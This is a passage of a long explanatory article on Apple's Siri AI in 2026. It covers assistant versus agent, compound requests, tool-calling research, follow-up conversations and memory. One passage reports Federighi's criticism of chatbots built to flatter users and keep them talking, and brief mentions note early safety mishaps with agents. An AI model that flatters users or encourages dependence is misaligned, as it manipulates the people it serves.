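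| Book a trip while the user does something else | A goal reached over many steps | The program | Agent |

The eclipse and the potluck are Apple's examples from the June announcement. Tom's Guide's *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* describes Rockwell demonstrating a version of the potluck to journalists. He asked what everyone was bringing, and Siri AI collected the answers from separate text messages. He then asked which drinks would go with the food, and Siri AI looked that up through Apple's web service. Siri AI did the work at each step, but Rockwell decided what the next step would be.

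Siri AI falls short on travel. *AI Agent元年，苹果是最后一个入局的巨头* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, gives the example of a user who asks only for help arranging next week's business trip to Tokyo. An agent would check flights, narrow down hotels, read the calendar, organise the meetings and come back with an itinerary. With the current Siri, the user still has to do this by hand. Booking the trip unattended goes further, because the program would also spend the user's money.

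*Apple is working on AI agent for device control* (The Straits Times, 2026), which carries Bloomberg's text, reports that iOS 27.3 lays the groundwork for Siri AI to book a car or a restaurant table through other companies' apps. This brings Apple closer to an agent, but a user who asks for one booking and gets it is still using an assistant.

The line between assistant and agent is blurry. If a language model is asked to repay someone for tickets and searches the messages first without being told to, it is, by a strict reading, an agent for two steps. MacDailyNews' *Apple explores agentic AI for Siri so it can finish tasks* (2026) describes systems that keep working towards a larger objective in the background, which is closer to what most people mean by the word. A practical sign of an agent is that it continues working after the user has put the phone down, as it would when tracking a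 refund for weeks or compiling a summary every Friday.

### Federighi's case against a chatbot

Craig Federighi explained in several interviews in June 2025 why Apple had not built a chatbot. Apple had postponed the new Siri and had no release date to offer. He gave his fullest reasons in The Wall Street Journal's *Apple Execs on What Went Wrong With Siri, iOS 26 and More* (2025). He said Apple wanted generative AI to improve the features people already used, sometimes without their noticing. "There's no destination, there's no app called Apple Intelligence," he said.

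He also argued that Apple did not have to make everything itself. When the internet arrived, nobody asked why Apple had no Amazon or web search of its own. People who wanted a chatbot could use ChatGPT, which Apple had built into its software because it thought ChatGPT was the best one.

His other reason was that Apple had other priorities. Some people were using voice chatbots for life advice and even as therapists. In Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview*, he called this reasonable, but "not the main thing we've set out to do at this time".

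A year later Apple introduced a Siri app, which is a destination where users can start conversations and return to old ones. Siri AI also answers general questions itself, which Federighi had been content to leave to ChatGPT. His statements about integration proved more accurate, since most of the ways to reach Siri AI start from what the user is already doing.

Federighi denied in June 2026 that anything had changed. He said that Apple saw Siri "not as a separate chatbot" but as a conversational tool built into the system. According to his full answer in MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Explains Why Apple Pivoted to a Siri Chatbot App* (2026), the team debated how people should return to an earlier chat and chose an app because iPhone users naturally look for such a thing on the home screen.

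This is a good reason for having the app, but it doesn't explain why Apple changed direction. Users need a way back to old chats only if Apple has already decided that long chats are worth having, and in 2025 Federighi had treated chat as a detour from getting things done. One MacRumors reader suggested a simpler explanation: "we changed our mind based on consumer expectations".

Apple was also working on chatbots internally in 2025, when Federighi argued against releasing one. The technology writer M.G. Siegler pointed this out at the time and mocked the claim that Apple never intended to ship a chatbot. Bloomberg's January report, as carried by The Star, described an internal app called Veritas that put a text-chat interface on the new Siri engine. But Veritas was only for testing, and Federighi had qualified his position with "at this time" and told the Journal that Siri should ultimately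 be as good as its competitors. His 2025 statements are best read as describing what Apple was ready to offer that year.

### Which word fits Siri AI

The case for calling Siri AI a chatbot is that its new features are those of a chatbot and that it could replace ChatGPT for some users. The old Siri could already set timers and send messages. Siri AI added long answers on almost any subject, follow-up questions, help with writing, discussion of pictures and an app that stores past conversations. Thurrott's *What If Siri … Just Worked?* calls that app "chatbot-style", and Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better* describes using Siri AI as "more like an actual chat" than a series of commands. MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, written after a month of use, expects its chatbot abilities to seriously threaten OpenAI's hold on people who use ChatGPT for free.

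But a chatbot is a program used mainly for open-ended conversation, and a list of new features doesn't show what people mainly use Siri AI for. Someone can use it all year to set timers, play music and check the weather without opening a conversation. Many kinds of software now include a chat window, which alone doesn't make them chatbots.

Federighi argues that Siri AI is an assistant because it works on what the user is already looking at, and that the app only offers the same abilities in another place. Apple's demonstrations support him. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) describes Siri finding and playing a podcast that someone had recommended in a message, and adding camping tips from an email to a packing list in Notes. Siri AI could still do both without the Siri app, though people would lose a convenient way to return to their conversations.

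Chatbots can act too, and some do more than Siri, which weakens this argument. MacSparky's *A Hopeful Word on the New Siri* (2026) is positive about the new Siri but says the reviewer's Claude setup can "run circles around anything Siri can pull off". That setup connects Anthropic's Claude to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving language models tools. The MacStories reviewer decided that Siri AI couldn't yet be his assistant, partly because it didn't support third-party apps. If the ability to act makes a program an assistant, then Claude is one too, and for these two users Siri AI is the weaker choice.

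Siri AI is best described as an assistant with a chatbot built in. It still operates the device, as the old Siri did, and people who never want a conversation can still use it. Bloomberg's label, "chatbot", was also reasonable because it fits much of what Apple added in 2026.

### How it behaves in conversation

Apple changed its position on chatbots, but it still does not want Siri to be a companion. MacRumors' *Apple's Craig Federighi* (2026) reports that in an interview after the keynote, Federighi ruled out using Siri as an AI boyfriend or girlfriend. He said that many existing chatbots are built to keep people talking, flatter them and agree with them too easily. They may encourage users to reveal things about themselves and then use that to form a connection. Apple designed Siri to decline romance and offer practical help instead.

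The hands-on review in iDrop News fits that description. The reviewer thought Siri AI sounded like "a professional assistant rather than a toady one" and preferred it to Google's Gemini for quick answers without padding. He still recommended Gemini or ChatGPT for exploring a subject in depth. This is one person's impression of the first test version. It is decent evidence that the answers are short and don't flatter, but little evidence of what happens when a lonely user comes back every night.

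Apple also has less reason than some competitors to keep people talking, since it makes much of its money from devices. Rockwell promised that Siri AI would not show users ads based on what it learns about their tastes, while Tom's Guide notes that other chatbot makers are exploring such ads. However, Apple offers more expressive voices on its more powerful devices and lets users adjust how expressive they are. A warm, lively voice makes software seem more like a person, even when it sticks to practical subjects.

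### The move towards an agent

In June Apple said it was "very early days" for agents that carry out long tasks, Axios reported. By November several rivals had released such agents. Meta's agent, Muse, which can book restaurants and travel, was second among free apps in Apple's App Store on 19 November. Apple is now giving the existing Siri AI more actions inside apps and separately developing an agent, which is much further from release.

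The extra actions are already in testing. *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026) reported on 3 November that developers could test custom actions and multi-step "skills" for their own apps and submit them to the App Store in spring. Gurman's newsletter of 8 November also covered Apple's apps. According to *Siri soll 2027 zum Agenten werden* (Rechsteiner, 2026), people testing iOS 27.3 can ask Siri AI what it can do in Apple's own apps and then have it do those things. Everyone else might get this in December, with third-party apps following in spring 2027 as a preview.

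The headline of AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) seems to mean that Siri won't get these abilities in Apple's own apps until spring either. Rechsteiner's version is more likely to be right, because it matches the timetable Apple gave developers and because, according to AppleInsider's own summary, testers can already use some of these abilities.

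In the same newsletter, Gurman wrote that Apple could make Siri "more like an agent" as early as 2027. Rechsteiner adds that Apple has not decided what form this would take and may drop the idea. Gizchina's *Apple Plans Agent Siri for 2027, China Waits* (2026) warned that the report rested on unnamed sources and a single newsletter, and advised readers not to buy an iPhone for agent features that don't exist yet. In 2024, some people bought an iPhone 16 for Siri features that Apple had advertised but not yet released.

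Apple itself provided better evidence less than two weeks later. Its job listing for a senior engineering manager described an agent "that can use a computer the way a capable person does". The agent would browse the web, work across apps, write and debug code, and hand parts of a job to specialised subagents. *Job posting seemingly confirms Apple is working on its own AI agent* (Washenko, 2026) quotes Apple's aim of making such tools "capable, reliable and safe". According to 凤凰网, another Apple listing asked for people who already use Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which are both coding agents.

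Apple also mentioned "general-purpose computer-use agents", which operate software through its screens, as a person would. To act in apps, Siri AI depends on App Intents, the framework developers use to declare what their apps can do. Rechsteiner cites 9to5Mac's view that this framework could give Apple an advantage in building an agent. The listing suggests that Apple doesn't plan to rely on it alone, presumably because the developers of many apps and websites will never declare everything a user might want. An agent that can click on anything can also do more damage. Apple wrote that such agents need strong permission controls, transparency and sandboxing (running a program in a closed-off space where its mistakes can't spread).

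The listings show that Apple is hiring people to build an agent, but not that it will release one. Bloomberg gave the only date, the end of 2027 at the earliest, and reported that development was still at an early stage.

Some critics consider that too late. Chawake (2026), in *Apple's AI agent may arrive too late as rivals race ahead*, argues that Apple's slow release cycle could leave Siri behind faster competitors. 凤凰网 calls Apple the last of the giants to enter the field in its headline, and reports that some rival agents already have tens of millions of users. A launch at the end of 2027 would come after even the usual September release date for iOS 28. Google, by contrast, overhauled its agent the same week Apple's listings appeared. John Ternus, Apple's new chief executive, seems to share some of this concern. Gurman reported that Ternus had been pressing Federighi to be more ambitious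 about AI, and MacDailyNews links that effort to changes in how Apple is developing iOS 28.

Ray Wang, an analyst at Constellation Research, took the opposite view in June. He told Axios that Apple was probably right to put privacy, security and trust first, and that "if it takes them longer to get there, it doesn't matter". Caution makes more sense for agents than for chatbots, because nobody may be watching when an agent makes a mistake. The Straits Times has reported early safety mishaps with Muse. It has also reported that the head of Singapore's central bank warned against giving agents the login details for financial accounts.

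But Wang's argument assumes that people will still be free to choose Apple's agent when it arrives. People can easily change chatbots, but leaving an agent that already has their accounts, habits and half-finished tasks is harder, so each month of delay probably hurts Apple more with agents than it did with chat.

Apple controls the devices that many of these competing agents run on. In the test version of macOS 27.3, users must complete 14 steps, up from four, before ChatGPT can operate their Mac. Apple presents the new warnings as protection for its customers, while some AI companies and users see them as an attempt to slow competitors.

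## Several requests in one prompt

In a compound request, the user names every step at once, whereas an agent chooses its own steps towards a goal. Gurman's example in the March report was asking Siri "to check the weather, create a calendar appointment and send a message", which Thurrott's *Apple Wants Siri to Act on Multiple Requests at Once* quotes in full.

A follow-up, unlike a compound request, comes in a later message, after the user has seen the first answer. A single request can also take several steps. "Pay my wife back for the tickets she texted me about" needs a search and then a payment, but the user asked only for the payment. A rough test for a compound request is to count the results the user would check afterwards. The ticket request has one, and Gurman's example has three.

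The test is harder to apply when one request uses the result of another. In MacRumors' example, a user asks Siri to get directions and send them to a friend. The user may want to see the directions too, or may only care that the friend gets them.

### Why the old Siri dropped the second half

The old Siri matched each sentence to one intent and filled in that intent's slots. A sentence with two requests has no single correct intent, so at best Siri could pick one request. The leftover words then went unused or ended up in the wrong slot. Stuff's *A new Siri update could have one killer feature* assumed that most iPhone owners had watched Siri "completely ignore the second half" of a request. A MacRumors reader joked that if you asked for a 30-minute timer and a reminder with 5 minutes left, Siri would set a timer for 35 minutes. A slot-filling system could plausibly make that mistake, because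 both numbers are durations and a timer has only one slot for a duration.

Engineers can get around this without a language model by cutting the sentence into pieces and classifying each piece. Another MacRumors reader wrote that his Amazon Echo speakers had accepted compound commands since 2019. It is hard to know where to cut, though. "Play Simon and Garfunkel and dim the lights" contains "and" twice, but only the second one separates two requests. Some pieces also depend on earlier words, as "another for seven" does in "Set an alarm for six and another for seven".

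### From one sentence to several actions

A language model reads the whole prompt and the list of available tools, and it can write several tool calls in one reply. Suppose the user says, "What's the weather tomorrow, put lunch with Sam in my calendar at noon, and text Priya happy birthday." The system has to find the three requests, match each one to an action, fill in the details, and decide what needs the user's approval.

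| Part of the prompt | Action | Details to fill in | Ask the user first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather tomorrow | Look up a forecast | The date and the phone's location | No, because nothing changes |
| Lunch with Sam | Create a calendar event | Title, date and start time | Perhaps not, because the user can delete it |
| Happy birthday | Send a message | Which Priya, and the wording | Yes, because a text is hard to take back |

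The lunch is probably tomorrow too, although the user said "tomorrow" only about the weather. A system that splits the sentence before interpreting it could easily book the lunch for today, while a model that reads the whole sentence can apply the date to both requests.

None of the three parts depends on another's result, so the software can run them in any order or all at once. If the user knows two people called Priya, the system has to ask which one, but it can look up the forecast and create the event in the meantime. The results then go back to the model, which writes one reply covering all three.

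### When one part depends on another

The request becomes harder if the text depends on the forecast: "Check Saturday's weather, put a picnic with Sam in my calendar at noon, and text him whether to bring an umbrella." The system has to look up the weather, add the result to the prompt and run the model again to write the text. A model that wrote all three calls at once would have to write the text without the forecast.

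Suppose the forecast is rain, and the calendar app returns an error because the user picked a calendar they can't edit. The message doesn't depend on the calendar event, so the software could send it anyway. The user would want that if Sam already knows about the picnic, but if the user was still planning it, Sam would get a puzzling text about an umbrella. A cautious system would leave the text until last, because it is the hardest step to undo, and check with the user before sending it if an earlier step failed. The final reply should then list what worked and what didn't. "Done" would be false, and "Something went wrong" would be almost as bad, because the user wouldn't know whether Sam had received the text and might send it again.

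Failures like this are fairly common even when each action is reliable. If three actions each succeed 95% of the time and their failures are independent, all three succeed about 86% of the time. In general, *n* independent actions with a success rate of *p* all succeed with probability *pⁿ*, so for three actions the result is 97% if each succeeds 99% of the time and 73% if each succeeds 90% of the time. Independence doesn't matter much for three actions at 95%. If the actions always fail together, for example because the phone misheard the whole sentence, the chance that all three succeed rises to 95%. If they never fail together, it drops to 85%.

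The odds of a failure would be the same with three separate requests, but the user would see each failure straight away and could repeat just that request. After a compound request, the user has to spot the missing part in a longer reply. An error in one part also affects any part that depends on it. For example, a wrong forecast leads to a wrong text message, which may look normal.

### How Siri AI reaches into apps

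Apple calls the software that coordinates these steps the system orchestrator. VKTR's *Apple Pushes AI Deeper Into the OS at WWDC 2026* (2026) quotes Federighi introducing it at the keynote. Apple says the orchestrator draws on the Spotlight index and the App Toolbox, which both work entirely on the device. The toolbox is presumably the collection of actions that apps make available, though Apple's announcement doesn't explain it further.

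Apps can't run each other's actions directly. Apple's engineers said in *Apple Intelligence Group Lab* (2026), a question session for developers, that Apple deliberately routed everything through the orchestrator for privacy and safety.

Developers describe their apps to the system through App Intents. Dan Niemeyer, an Apple engineer, explained the framework in Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* (2026), using a sample chat app:

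- **Entities** are the things in an app, such as a contact or a message.
- **Intents** are the actions, such as sending a message, together with the details each action needs.
- **Schemas** are Apple's standard definitions of common entities and actions. Apple groups them into domains such as mail, photos and messages.

If a developer adopts the schema for sending a message, Siri is already set up to require a recipient and some text, and to ask for whichever is missing. The developer doesn't have to write software to interpret the user's words.

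Requests that span two apps also need what Apple calls content transfer. Niemeyer's example was "email my wife this reply from Bubbles", where Bubbles is a character in the chat app. The chat app exports the reply in a format other apps can read. The receiving app either matches the content to an existing item or creates a new one. A compound request also needs content transfer whenever an action in one app uses a result from another.

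Confirmation comes last, when Siri has all the details and is ready to act. Apple's *Explore advanced App Intents features for Siri and Apple Intelligence* (2026) describes unintended side effects as "a known risk with Large Language Models". Siri may change a private calendar event without asking, but ask before changing one that has other attendees. The app must mark the event as shared for this to work, because Siri treats content as private by default. If a developer lets Siri send messages but not draft them, the app will not build in Apple's programming tool, since the user may need to see a draft before approving it.

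These rules apply to each action separately, so a prompt with three parts could require several confirmations. Siri may also ask which of two similarly named contacts the user means. Apple advises developers to ask such questions sparingly, and a compound request saves the user little time if Siri interrupts it with three of them.

### Fixed schemas and the November change

When Siri AI launched, its natural-language requests worked only in domains where Apple had written schemas, according to MacStories' *Posts tagged with "Siri AI"*. For anything else, the user had to say a set phrase that included the app's name. One unsupported part could therefore make an otherwise simple compound request fail. Someone at the group lab pointed out in a question that there was no schema for finance, which would rule out many requests to pay someone and then text them about it. Developers also struggled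 to find out what the limits were, and one in zulfishah's forum thread *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27* called Apple's documentation "ambiguous and at times contradictory".

Another questioner at the June lab asked why Apple had chosen fixed schemas over skills, which are instructions written in Markdown, a simple text format. The engineers replied that fixed schemas made Siri's behaviour more consistent, predictable and private. Yet the skills that developers began testing five months later are written in Markdown. *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple as saying that these skills teach Siri AI "how to combine several actions into a single experience". Developers can also offer their own actions to Siri as tools, without a matching schema. Apple still recommends schemas where they fit, because it has already made sure that Siri responds to them.

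MacStories reports that an app can have up to 40 tools and that a skill can chain up to 32 tool calls. Requests that use these tools go to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI. One reason may be that the on-device model Apple offers developers can handle only 4,096 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and 40 tool descriptions of 100 tokens each would nearly fill that.

A long chain of calls is reliable only if each call is very reliable. If each of 32 calls worked 99% of the time, the chain would succeed only about 72% of the time. For the chain to reach 95%, each call would have to work about 99.8% of the time. Skills also cover only the combinations a developer anticipated, so they may not cover the compound requests users make up on the spot.

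Shortcuts may be a better choice for a combination that someone uses repeatedly, though it is too much work for a one-time request like the lunch and birthday text. In iOS 27, the user can describe a task and the Shortcuts app assembles the steps. One of Apple's examples sets the morning alarm each evening according to the next day's first calendar event. The user can see and correct the steps, and the shortcut then repeats the same sequence.

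### Research on calling several tools

Many language models can now make several tool calls in one step. *W&D* (2026), a paper about research agents, contrasts this "parallel" calling with the older pattern, in which a model makes one call and waits for the result before making the next. It also tests ways to control the number of calls, such as stating the required number in the standing instructions.

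The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard is a common test of tool use. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) used a version with 2,501 test items. The leaderboard's "parallel" tasks need several calls for one prompt, and the model has to work out how many. Its "parallel multiple" tasks, the closest to Gurman's example, also make the model choose among several tools. However, *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) notes that none of the single-turn tasks it used from the leaderboard need the output of one call as the input to another. A perfect score on those tasks therefore doesn't show that a model would check the forecast before texting Sam.

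*SimpleTool* (2026) gives a phone example: "Turn on my flashlight and show me the nearest bookstore on the map." Its system writes only one call each time it runs, so the researchers broke such prompts into steps. At each step, the model receives the original request and the calls made so far, then produces the next one. During training, the researchers shuffled the earlier calls to teach the model that the order of independent actions doesn't matter. A model limited to one call at a time can therefore still handle a compound request, but it has to run once for each part.

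*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares writing tool calls as separate structured instructions with writing them together in a short script. One test measured whether a model issued every call that a prompt required. With separate instructions, one model's accuracy began to drop when a prompt needed more than 13 calls, but with scripts it stayed nearly perfect regardless of the number of calls. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, however, scored 96.9% on one test with separate instructions and only 90.6% with scripts, because it made errors with line breaks in scripts that ran calls in parallel.

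Few people will put 13 requests in one sentence, so a capable model is unlikely to forget the birthday text. Dependent calls are a more serious problem. With separate instructions, the model waited for the first result before making the second call, but with a script it wrote both calls at once and filled in the value between them from its training. That can work for a stable fact, such as a country's capital, but no model can know Saturday's weather from its training. The paper also notes that an answer can count as correct without showing that the model ran the tools. A test of an assistant needs to check whether the event is in the calendar and whether the right text reached Sam.

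### What Siri AI does in practice

Siri AI can carry out at least some compound requests, though Apple didn't present this as a separate feature in June. Two days after the announcement, MacRumors tried the first test version and reported that Siri AI "can do multiple tasks that are included in the same request". In July, Federico Viticci of MacStories wrote that it could often handle several requests in one command, such as setting several timers. Timers are about the easiest case, because the model repeats one action with different numbers and no timer depends on another.

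Viticci also tried a request whose second step depended on the first. He asked Siri AI to get his latest screenshot and frame it with a shortcut he had made. It picked an older screenshot, then said it couldn't perform the two actions in sequence. When he asked it to copy the screenshot to the clipboard instead, it asked him to confirm and then said it couldn't do that either. He could tell from these replies what had failed, but he wrote that very often he got only "Uh oh, something went wrong". He had the impression that this happened more when Siri took longer to think. If he was right, compound requests would fail this way more often than simple ones, since they usually need more work.

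Some requests look compound but are simpler. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri* lists a request for directions to the post office with a stop at a coffee shop on the way, which Siri can handle as one route in one app.

Apple's demonstrations mostly split long tasks into several prompts. At the keynote, Apple's Justin Titi asked about World Cup matches, then about dishes from the two countries, then about a recipe his daughter had sent him. He then had Siri turn the answers into a menu and text it to a group. Cult of Mac's *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple’s claims* (2026) describes the demonstration and a similar test on the first beta. Siri completed every step the tester asked for, producing a menu and then a shopping list in Reminders, but the list included ground beef for chili and none of the other chili ingredients.

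There is less evidence about the released version. *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci's (2026) September review, lists the ability to act in the apps people already use among Siri AI's main advantages, but still finds its models weaker than the competition. In *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, Persaud (2026) describes asking it to find a holiday booking in her email, then to find a friend's message about the airport transfer, and then to open a new message to that friend. All three requests worked, but she made each one separately. She also reports that Siri sometimes went silent after a request, often enough for her to call it a trend.

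*Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that the journalist David Pogue tried 125 requests in the week of the release. If the "100+" in the headline counts the requests that worked, at least 80% of them did. At exactly 80%, three independent requests of that kind would all succeed only about half the time. This is a rough figure, since Pogue was exploring what Siri could do and may have picked harder requests than people make every day.

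The released Siri AI very probably handles simple compound requests, because the test versions did and Apple had no obvious reason to remove the ability. It is much less certain whether it can reliably handle requests in which one part depends on another.

Apple's support pages do suggest that it expects people to make such requests. From iOS 27.3, Siri AI will have a daily limit on "advanced" requests, which will be higher for people who pay for certain iCloud+ storage plans. One of Apple's examples of an advanced request, quoted by MacStories, asks Siri to text Mark the address of Annika's party and tell him when to leave home. Siri has to find the address and work out the travel time before it can write the message. "Text Mark that Annika's party is at 123 Main Street" is an everyday request because the user supplies the address, and it still works after the user reaches the limit.

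## Conversations that continue

Someone who leaves a detail out of a request can add it in the next message if the assistant can still use the earlier one. Gurman reported that the new Siri would hold continuing conversations, which can mean at least three things.

The assistant may use earlier messages in a conversation to interpret new ones. If a user asks about the weather in Lisbon and then "And on Sunday?", it treats the second question as being about Lisbon too. It may let the user reopen an old conversation, so that on Thursday they can return to one from Monday about planning a trip. Or it may remember facts about the user from one conversation to the next. A user who mentions a peanut allergy while planning the trip would then get recipes without peanuts a month later.

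Siri AI keeps track of context within a conversation and lets users reopen old conversations. Its memory between conversations is much more limited. It can reportedly search old chats, but Apple still seems to be building a lasting store of facts about the user.

### How a follow-up works

A language model keeps no record of its previous reply. The software around it saves the conversation and includes the earlier messages in the prompt each time the user sends a new one. When the user asks "And on Sunday?", the model receives the question about Lisbon, its own answer and the new question, so it can infer that the user wants Sunday's forecast for Lisbon.

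*A Survey of LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that in a continuing conversation, models may not connect a message to the earlier ones it depends on, and they may miss what the user has left unsaid.

A reviewer for Techlicious, who sets several alarms a few minutes apart, tried this on a beta in July 2026. Siri AI got all three steps right:

| Request | What it depends on | What Siri AI did |
|---|---|---|
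| Turn on the 7:30 alarm | Nothing earlier | Turned it on |
| Ask what other alarms there are around that time | "That time" is 7:30, from the first request | Listed the alarms at 7:33 and 7:36 |
| Turn those on as well | "Those" are the two alarms in Siri's answer | Turned both on |

The last request is the hardest because the reviewer never mentioned 7:33 or 7:36. Those times appeared only in Siri's answer, so the software has to save its own replies as well as the user's messages. The old Siri could have recognised "turn those on" as a request about alarms, but it would have had no alarm times to put in the slot. According to the reviewer, it could no longer follow the conversation once the user stopped naming exact times.

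Siri AI also answered a question about World Cup results and then one about the number of red cards in the game. When the reviewer asked for the latest transaction in Messages, it found a payment from earlier in the day instead. The reviewer pointed this out, and Siri searched again and found the right one.

Siri did worse with questions about the past. It found no record of calls from a contact who had phoned several times in recent weeks, and none of the reviewer's completed reminders about calling an accountant. Siri had to search other apps for the calls and reminders, whereas in the alarm test the conversation already contained everything it needed to interpret "those". These are one person's tests of an unfinished version, but they suggest that Siri AI can follow a short conversation well even when its search is poor.

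A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens. The conversation shares this space with the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and any search results. If each exchange of question and answer took up 300 tokens, 13 exchanges would nearly fill the 4,096-token window of Apple's on-device model for developers, even with nothing else in the prompt. Siri AI can also use larger models on servers, and such models usually have much bigger windows.

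When a conversation becomes too long for the model's context window, the software can drop the oldest messages, replace them with a summary, or search them for passages that seem relevant. Any of these can lose a detail that matters later. If a user mentioned a peanut allergy in the first message and the software has dropped that message, the model may suggest satay without any sign that something is missing.

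Long conversations also take more computing. If each of *n* exchanges adds *t* tokens, the model receives *t* tokens the first time, 2*t* the second time and so on, for a total of *tn*(*n* + 1)/2. Twenty exchanges of 300 tokens make a conversation of 6,000 tokens, but the model receives 63,000 tokens in total. Engineers can avoid much of the repeated work by saving the results of earlier calculations.

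### When the details arrive one at a time

Each request in the alarm test was clear once the model had the earlier messages. Models have more trouble when the user starts with a vague request and fills in the details later. Suppose someone asks for a Friday dinner menu, then adds, one message at a time, that there will be six guests, that two are vegan, and that the oven is broken. A model that first suggested roast lamb should now discard that menu, but it may keep adjusting the roast.

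*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 models in simulated conversations on six kinds of text-generation task. Each model got the information either in one complete prompt or piece by piece over several messages. On average, the models did 39% worse when the information came in pieces, and even the best ones did significantly worse.

Most of this drop came from models becoming less reliable. On a good run, a model could still do nearly as well as before, but its results varied much more between runs. Models that went wrong during a conversation did not recover.

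The researchers deliberately withheld information the model needed, which gave it a chance to guess wrong early. A user who asks for a football score and then for the number of red cards isn't withholding anything, so the result does not mean that 39% of follow-ups fail.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that performance drops but dispute the reason. They argue that the models can do the tasks but misinterpret what the user means. Their method for addressing these misinterpretations significantly reduced the drop across a range of models.

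In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) reduced it by training models with a form of distillation in which the same model is both teacher and student. As the student, the model gets information over several messages and learns to match the answers it gives as the teacher, when all the information is in one prompt. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached between 92% and 100% of their single-prompt performance.

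The results of this training partly support Liu and colleagues, because a model that can learn from its own single-prompt answers must already have been able to do the task. Users still get the worse answer, whether the cause is a lack of ability or a misunderstanding. Chen and colleagues wrote in May 2026, a year after the first study, that even the most capable models still had the problem.

All three papers came out before Siri AI, so none tested it. The corrected transaction shows Siri AI can recover from at least one mistake, but searching for a different payment is much easier than abandoning half a plan. The research suggests users may do better, when a long conversation has gone wrong, to start a new one with all the details in the first message.

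### The Siri app and its history

Users can return to earlier conversations in the Siri app. Miller (2026), in *iOS 27 adds an all-new app to your iPhone’s Home Screen*, notes that iPhones have not come with a separate Siri app before. The app is also available on the iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Vision Pro. iCloud syncs the conversation history across devices, so a user can start a chat on a Mac and continue it on an iPhone.

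The app shows past conversations as a list or a grid of cards. Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27*, written during the public beta, describes a button for searching old chats and the same "+" button for attachments as in the Dynamic Island. Users can press and hold a conversation to pin, rename or delete it. Mendes (2026) reports in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* that users can also switch the app from Siri to ChatGPT.

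Intriago (2026) wrote in *Siri App* in July that the app keeps a record of every request, but Engadget reported that it leaves out some short commands, such as setting a timer or playing a song. Engadget is more likely to be right because it names specific exceptions, though Apple may have changed the app between the two beta versions. Leaving out short commands makes sense because it makes longer conversations easier to find.

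When someone reopens a chat, the software presumably puts the saved messages back into the prompt so the model can continue from there. Some of those messages may be out of date. If the user asked for a forecast on Monday and comes back on Thursday, Monday's forecast is still in the conversation, and Siri needs to look up the weather again instead of repeating it.

Apple promises that Private Cloud Compute keeps no data from the requests it handles. The saved history is stored separately, on the user's devices and in iCloud. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, iCloud syncs the history with end-to-end encryption, so only the user's devices, not Apple, can decrypt it. When a follow-up needs the server, the device presumably has to resend the earlier messages, since the server hasn't kept them.

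Apple makes an exception for people who agree to help improve Siri and Apple Intelligence. It collects their conversation history from the Siri app and may review it. Apple stores this data under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't tied to the user's Apple Account. This offers less protection to people who typed identifying details, such as their name and address, into the chat.

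### Deleting old conversations

Users can keep their chats for 30 days, one year or forever under "Keep Conversations" in Settings, so Gurman was right in May about automatic deletion.

Siri keeps conversations forever by default. Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts* criticised this, describing the old Siri as a tool that answered and forgot, and the new one as a "permanent digital diary" that could hold years of health questions and half-finished messages. The old Siri did keep some records, because Apple's devices store transcripts of Siri requests to personalise the assistant even when Siri AI is off, but a long conversation about a symptom reveals more than a list of timers.

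Encryption addresses only part of this criticism. It protects the history from Apple and from anyone who breaks into Apple's servers, but someone who picks up the user's unlocked Mac can read the same chats that are on the iPhone. Deleting chats after 30 days limits how much that person would find.

Intriago found that the app doesn't ask for confirmation before deleting a single conversation and has no folder for recovering deleted chats. Because the history syncs, an accidental deletion on one device presumably removes the conversation from the others.

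### Remembering the user

In January, Gurman reported that Apple was considering sharp limits on what the chatbot could remember. Cult of Mac's *Apple’s AI-powered Siri may forget your chats by design* said that putting privacy first would give Siri an edge over competitors but could make its answers worse. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude use past conversations and saved memories to learn what a user needs. Six days before the keynote, MacRumors (2026) still expected Siri to "remember details about the user".

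Siri AI can find some of these details without remembering them, because it can search the user's messages and mail. For example, it can find a peanut allergy in an email the user once sent to a restaurant. But if the user has mentioned the allergy only to Siri, Siri has to get it from an old conversation.

iOS 27.2 reportedly has a way to do this. Quintet (2026), in *Apple May Be Teaching Siri AI to Remember People and Routines*, relays the findings of pdfu, a reverse engineer who studies Apple's code. According to pdfu, Siri AI's chat recall combines two kinds of search. Full-text search looks for the same words. Vector search compares lists of numbers that represent meaning, so a search for "nut allergy" can find a message such as "peanuts make me ill".

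Even a good search can miss a relevant message if the software doesn't look for it. When a user asks for a dinner recipe without mentioning allergies, the search may find last month's pasta recipe but miss the message about the user's peanut allergy. A separate record of the allergy would be more dependable, because the software could add it to the prompt whenever the user asks about food.

Apple appears to be working on such records. In the code of iOS 27.3, pdfu found a "memory graph" covering the user's relationships, places, routines and health. It uses Kùzu, a database Apple acquired in 2025 that stores connections between things. Small records called "memory atoms" sit alongside the graph. They hold facts, opinions, intentions and events, and are labelled by time, place, people and topic. *Apple memory graph uses 60 questions to size up your health habits* (Chawake, 2026) reported on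 16 November that the graph uses the questions to find out what motivates a user, what gets in their way and what resources they have.

Much of this is unfinished. According to Quintet, the code had no process for creating memory atoms, and Apple had not announced the system. The code is good evidence that Apple is trying to build a longer memory, but it doesn't show when or whether users will get it.

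A store of facts would also complicate deletion. If Siri AI records a health problem from a chat and the user later deletes that chat, the record could remain. Someone who chose to delete conversations after 30 days would reasonably expect the record to disappear too.

### Reminders to take a break

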